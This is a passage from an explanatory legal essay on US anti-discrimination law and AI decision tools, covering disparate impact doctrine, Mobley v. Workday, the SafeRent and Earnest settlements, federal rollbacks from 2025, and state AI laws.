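Many discrimination laws forbid decisions made "on the basis of" a protected characteristic. In ABA Journal's *Anti-discrimination laws are faltering in the face of artificial intelligence*, the lawyer Andrew Burt and his colleague Eleanor Runde argue that these words fit AI badly. An AI system finds correlations in large datasets, and even its makers often cannot explain why it made a particular decision. If nobody can identify the reason, it is hard to prove that the reason was race or sex. Burt and Runde write that the laws still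 apply to software, but are hard to enforce when several companies contribute to one decision and each regulator covers only part of the economy.

Disparate impact is the best answer to this objection because it doesn't require a discriminatory reason. The objection is stronger where the law requires intent, as the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection does. A court would then have to decide whether to consider the intent of the people whose past decisions became training data, the developers or the users.

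A disparate treatment claim can still succeed in some cases. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court asked whether an employer would have made a different decision if the employee's sex had been different. Software makes this easy to test, because an auditor can submit the same application twice and change one trait, as the iTutorGroup applicant did with her birth date. But the test can miss proxies. If an auditor changed "female" to "male" on a résumé that lists a women's college, a system that marks down the college would give both versions the same low score.

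Proxies also make a disparate impact case harder for applicants when the employer defends its tool. The Harvard chapter cites an argument by the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz that companies will usually find this defense easy. A system uses a proxy because it helps predict the outcome the company chose, and the company can present that prediction as a business necessity. As AI becomes common, applicants may also struggle to show that a method without AI would work as well.

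Both problems are less serious than they look. A tool can accurately predict something that has little to do with the job. Amazon's tool learned to favour people who resembled the company's earlier recruits, which does not show that those people would do the work better. The alternative can also use AI, since developers can often train several models that are about equally accurate but differ in how they treat each group. The applicant's main difficulty is practical, because finding such a model usually requires the employer's data and an expert to analyse it.

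### The legal risk of correcting a disparity

A company that adjusts its system to help one group may face a lawsuit from another. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about a promotion exam for New Haven firefighters, the Supreme Court held that an employer that takes such a step because of race needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. White candidates had qualified for promotion at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates, but the Court held that this gap was not enough on its own. It did not decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional.

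Doubts about that have grown since 2023, when the Court ruled against Harvard's use of race in admissions. The Harvard chapter surveyed 75 proposed and enacted state and federal measures against AI discrimination. More than 80 percent regulate a system's outputs, for example by requiring companies to test, report or adjust them. If courts treated every such adjustment for race as intentional discrimination, many of these measures could be struck down.

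The chapter proposes either a special exception for AI or a narrow reading of both decisions, which would let organisations correct human and automated systems that look neutral but produce biased results. It favours the narrow reading, which is reasonable because the Harvard case was about university admissions and neither decision struck down disparate impact law. But a company cannot be sure that courts will accept that reading.

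Meta's settlement shows how the problem could arise. Meta told ProPublica that its new system would match the "estimated race or ethnicity" of an advertisement's audience to that of the people eligible to see it. A challenger would attack this use of estimated race to change results. The court approved the settlement a year before the Harvard decision, and neither side had a reason to object. A user who misses one advertisement also loses less than a firefighter who misses a promotion.

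Employers have less freedom than Meta had. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden them to adjust employment test scores or use different pass marks because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that added points to every woman's score in a screening tool would probably break that rule, even if it was trying to remove a bias against women.

Vogel's advice to test still holds. Measuring results by race or sex does not change anyone's result, and Burt and Runde recommend collecting demographic data because a company that ignores these characteristics may not notice a disparity. Vogel's advice on what to do after testing is less complete. The article urges companies to examine AI tools before deployment and reduce their bias, but its section on hiring does not discuss *Ricci*.

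The safest correction is to remove a criterion that does not predict job performance for all applicants. The riskiest is to adjust individual scores by sex. Other methods are harder to classify. For example, a developer might use applicants' sex during training to reject versions of a model with large disparities between men and women, then withhold that information when the model scores real people. The Supreme Court has not decided whether an employer may do this.

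A company may be unable to correct some tools with confidence, as Amazon found, and may then have to stop using them.

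## From 2025: federal agencies retreat, private and state cases continue

The federal agencies' 2023 promise to enforce existing law against biased AI lasted less than two years. On 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump returned to office, the EEOC removed its AI hiring guidance from its website, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*. The Labor Department marked its guidance on AI at work as possibly out of date. With these changes, employers lost an official explanation of how the agencies read the law.

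A larger change followed on 23 April 2025, when Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (Federal Register, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, 2025). The order does not single out AI. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), it directed all agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and required a review of pending investigations, lawsuits and court-approved settlements that relied on the doctrine. The White House argued that the doctrine pushes organisations to balance their results by race. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights replies in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order misunderstands the law.

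### What an administration can remove alone

A president can tell agencies which cases to bring but cannot repeal an act of Congress or overrule the Supreme Court. The protection that remains in each area therefore depends on the source of disparate impact liability there.

| Area | Source of impact liability | Federal change | Private impact claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | The text of Title VII, since 1991 | The EEOC stopped investigating complaints based only on impact | Still available |
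| Housing | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | The housing department proposed removing its rules | Still available |
| Credit | A regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The CFPB removed impact liability from the regulation | Uncertain |
| Programmes with federal money | Regulations under Title VI | The Justice Department removed its impact rules | Unavailable since 2001 |

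The EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would end investigations based solely on disparate impact. In a letter to the agency's chair, Representative Bobby Scott, a Democrat, called this an affront to Title VII. Workers can still sue, but without the agency's investigative powers.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 selection guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a final rule but expected to finish in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. The guidelines tell employers how to show that a selection method is related to the job. Without them, employers would lack a familiar way to defend a tool but would still face lawsuits from applicants.

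The commissioners have also voted two to one to propose ending the reports that give the EEOC demographic data on employers' workforces, according to Seyfarth.

**Housing.** On 14 January 2026, the housing department proposed removing the disparate impact rules it adopted in 2013 (Federal Register, 2026). It proposed leaving the interpretation of disparate impact liability to the courts, according to NCSHA, an association of state housing agencies. The change was still only a proposal in late April, when *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described its likely effects. Tenants could still sue under the 2015 Supreme Court decision, but judges would no longer have the department's step-by-step test.

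**Credit.** Borrowers have lost more protection. The credit regulation had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC, a consumer law group. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB removed it in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed. The rule took effect on 21 July.

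The CFPB now reads the words "on the basis of" as excluding a decision's effects, according to KPMG (2026). Courts may disagree, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges not to defer to an agency merely because a statute is unclear. However, the credit statute protects lenders that follow a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later rejects the rule, so a lender might escape liability for what it did before the ruling.

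Mortgage applicants can still rely on the Fair Housing Act. Applicants for credit cards or student loans have no federal alternative, although states including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, so the CFPB cannot abolish that duty.

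In December 2025, the Justice Department removed its Title VI disparate impact rules for recipients of federal funding. Because private citizens could not enforce those rules, nobody else can bring the cases the department has given up.

AI companies still face federal scrutiny under existing law on matters other than bias. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations.

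### Mobley v. Workday

The most important private case did not depend on the EEOC. Derek Mobley filed a charge with the agency in 2021, and the agency dismissed it the next year, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. He sued Workday in February 2023, but not the employers that had rejected him. The EEOC later supported his case, before the administration changed.

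Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract role he already held there.

Title VII and the laws on age and disability discrimination cover "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be such an agent because employers had allegedly given it a traditional part of hiring, the power to reject or advance applicants. She wrote that treating software differently from people "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern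 era."

This theory does not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and then rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the decision. Lin contrasted this with a tool that recommends whom to interview. Mobley had found the jobs himself, so she also rejected his separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

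Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but the federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, does not treat knowledge alone as intent. The ruling weakens the Brookings suggestion that a court might infer intent from such knowledge. Mobley can ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence that Workday meant to discriminate.

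Chang argues that the agent theory can survive the loss of the EEOC's guidance because it rests on the words of the statute and the ordinary legal meaning of "agent." The difficulty is that an agent normally acts under its client's control, but an employer cannot inspect the rules inside Workday's software. Chang answers that employers keep the right to switch off features, override results or end the contract. Chang's reading is reasonable, but Lin is a trial judge, and when she ruled, the Ninth Circuit had not decided whether an outside company can be liable as an agent in this way.

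### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people must choose to join. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, believed this was the first such ruling in the country on age discrimination by AI in hiring. The case could be very large, since Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. The ruling did not find that Workday had discriminated. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) explains that the first stage requires relatively little proof and that the court is stricter once the parties have gathered evidence.

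The age claim also depends on whether the age statute lets job applicants bring impact claims. In March 2026 Lin held that it does, disagreeing with two federal appeals courts. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately. The Ninth Circuit could therefore reject the claim after years of litigation.

By then three more applicants had joined Mobley as named plaintiffs, adding claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In September 2026 they asked Lin to certify class actions, as the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). A class action generally includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out.

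Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's main arguments:

- For most of those 15,000 people, "there is no evidence" that its AI features ever scored or screened them.
- Each employer chooses which features to use, and its recruiters decide whom to reject.
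- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday also says the applicants described the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If so, about four in five of those employers could not have used the features to reject anyone. This weakens the inference Lin drew in 2024 from Mobley's many rejections, which had Workday's platform in common. But it does not show that the tools are unbiased, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will report rejections whatever caused them. A fair test would compare how often the tools advanced applicants from each group.

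Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The applicants have not yet proved that the tools caused a disparity, or that Workday acted as an agent in practice. The court has not decided whether the needs of the jobs justified the tools.

### What the case means for employers

Vogel warns deployers that they will be the ones found liable, but the leading case on AI hiring is against a developer. Employers can still be liable too. Lin's theory adds the vendor as a possible defendant, but she repeated the older rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring. If the court accepts Workday's defence that employers made the decisions, the obvious next step for rejected applicants is to sue those employers.

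In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Workday's contract says that customers own the data, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The applicants have already demanded data directly from some customers, and some of those have replied that Workday should provide it.

The same ruling complicates Vogel's advice to test and keep records. Workday did not have to disclose its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood recommend that companies organise their tests this way. But a company generally cannot rely on results in court while keeping them secret, so an employer that wants to use its records as a defence, as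 Vogel recommends, must plan to disclose at least some of them.

Employers should not treat a vendor's statement that it tests for bias as evidence of what the tests found. Workday published a fact sheet saying it tested, but the court held that this did not require it to show the tests to the applicants. An employer could require access to the results in its contract with the vendor before relying on the tool.

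### A private settlement and a state action

Two settlements produced more definite results than Mobley has so far. In the first, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, sued the tenant screening company SafeRent after a landlord rejected her application. She and other renters alleged that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and ignored the housing vouchers that would have paid much of their rent. They said this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants.

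SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million, and a federal judge approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, the company may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated it. As in Mobley, the renters could sue the company that supplied the score even though a landlord made the final decision.

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI lending model for unfair results. She said one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. That input is a proxy, but Earnest had also used a written rule, like the one in the iTutorGroup case, to automatically refuse some applicants because of their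 immigration status.

Earnest denied wrongdoing. It agreed to test its models, write policies for them, keep records and report to the attorney general. Vogel recommends much the same measures for responsible AI governance, but here a state made them compulsory. The case also shows how states can act on student loans, where federal regulators have since abandoned disparate impact.

### State AI laws and the federal response

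Some states have gone beyond existing law. Colorado's 2024 AI act requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when they use AI in important decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Lawmakers postponed it in 2025, and HR Dive reported in March 2026 that it was due to take effect at the end of June. New York City also requires annual bias audits of AI hiring tools.

The Trump administration has tried to limit such laws. The April 2025 order told the attorney general to consider whether federal authority overrides state disparate impact laws, according to the National Association of Realtors. A second order, in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and criticised Colorado's by name. Neither order can cancel a state law. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to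 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but Senator Ted Cruz called for one again in September.

Even a successful challenge to Colorado's act would not necessarily affect older state laws. In June 2026 Lin let the applicants in Mobley proceed under California's general employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are. Because Workday allegedly runs its tools from California, applicants in other states may also be able to sue under the law.

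### Vogel's case, and whether existing law is enough

Vogel continued to warn companies as federal enforcement declined. In 2025 she published *Governing the Machine*, a guide to AI governance, with Ray Eitel-Porter and Paul Dongha. That September she told Tech Brew that a significant increase in liability was "a sure thing," because AI can cause serious harm and the companies involved are wealthy. Her prediction covered all kinds of AI litigation, including privacy and intellectual property. It is less certain for bias alone, since the government has given up many of the cases it could have brought.

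Her argument about timing is stronger. Vogel said that a company often needs 18 months to two years to build a governance system, so it cannot wait for the courts. Mobley supports this, because the proposed age collective reaches back to September 2020, and a company that starts testing after it is sued cannot correct decisions it made years earlier.

The dispute over whether existing law is enough is about Vogel's claim, not Vogel personally. Brookings wants Congress to pass a disparate impact law covering any AI that affects people's rights or opportunities, and the Leadership Conference also wants stronger protection. Brookings argues that courts have weakened the existing statutes and that enforcement depends on who is president. It made the second point before the 2025 order confirmed it.

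Brookings also identifies areas that existing law barely covers. In 2019, researchers found that a widely used hospital algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The algorithm used past spending to measure illness, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Brookings says that no general federal law forbids disparate impact in health care, so complying with existing statutes, as Vogel advises, cannot fully solve this problem.

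Lyons (2025) takes the opposite side in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Lyons argues that an applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm from a biased supervisor as from a bad algorithm, so the same law should apply to both. Lyons adds that special rules for AI would discourage companies from using tools that might be fairer than people, and would favour large firms that can afford to comply. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which using AI is no defence to a consumer protection claim.

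That is close to Vogel's starting point, but it works only if someone enforces the existing law. Lyons also accepts that if AI reveals decisions that the law does not adequately cover, "the fault is with the law." Congress could meet both his objection and Brookings' concern about health care by extending disparate impact to those decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Congress would also have to let patients sue, because otherwise enforcement would depend on each administration's willingness.
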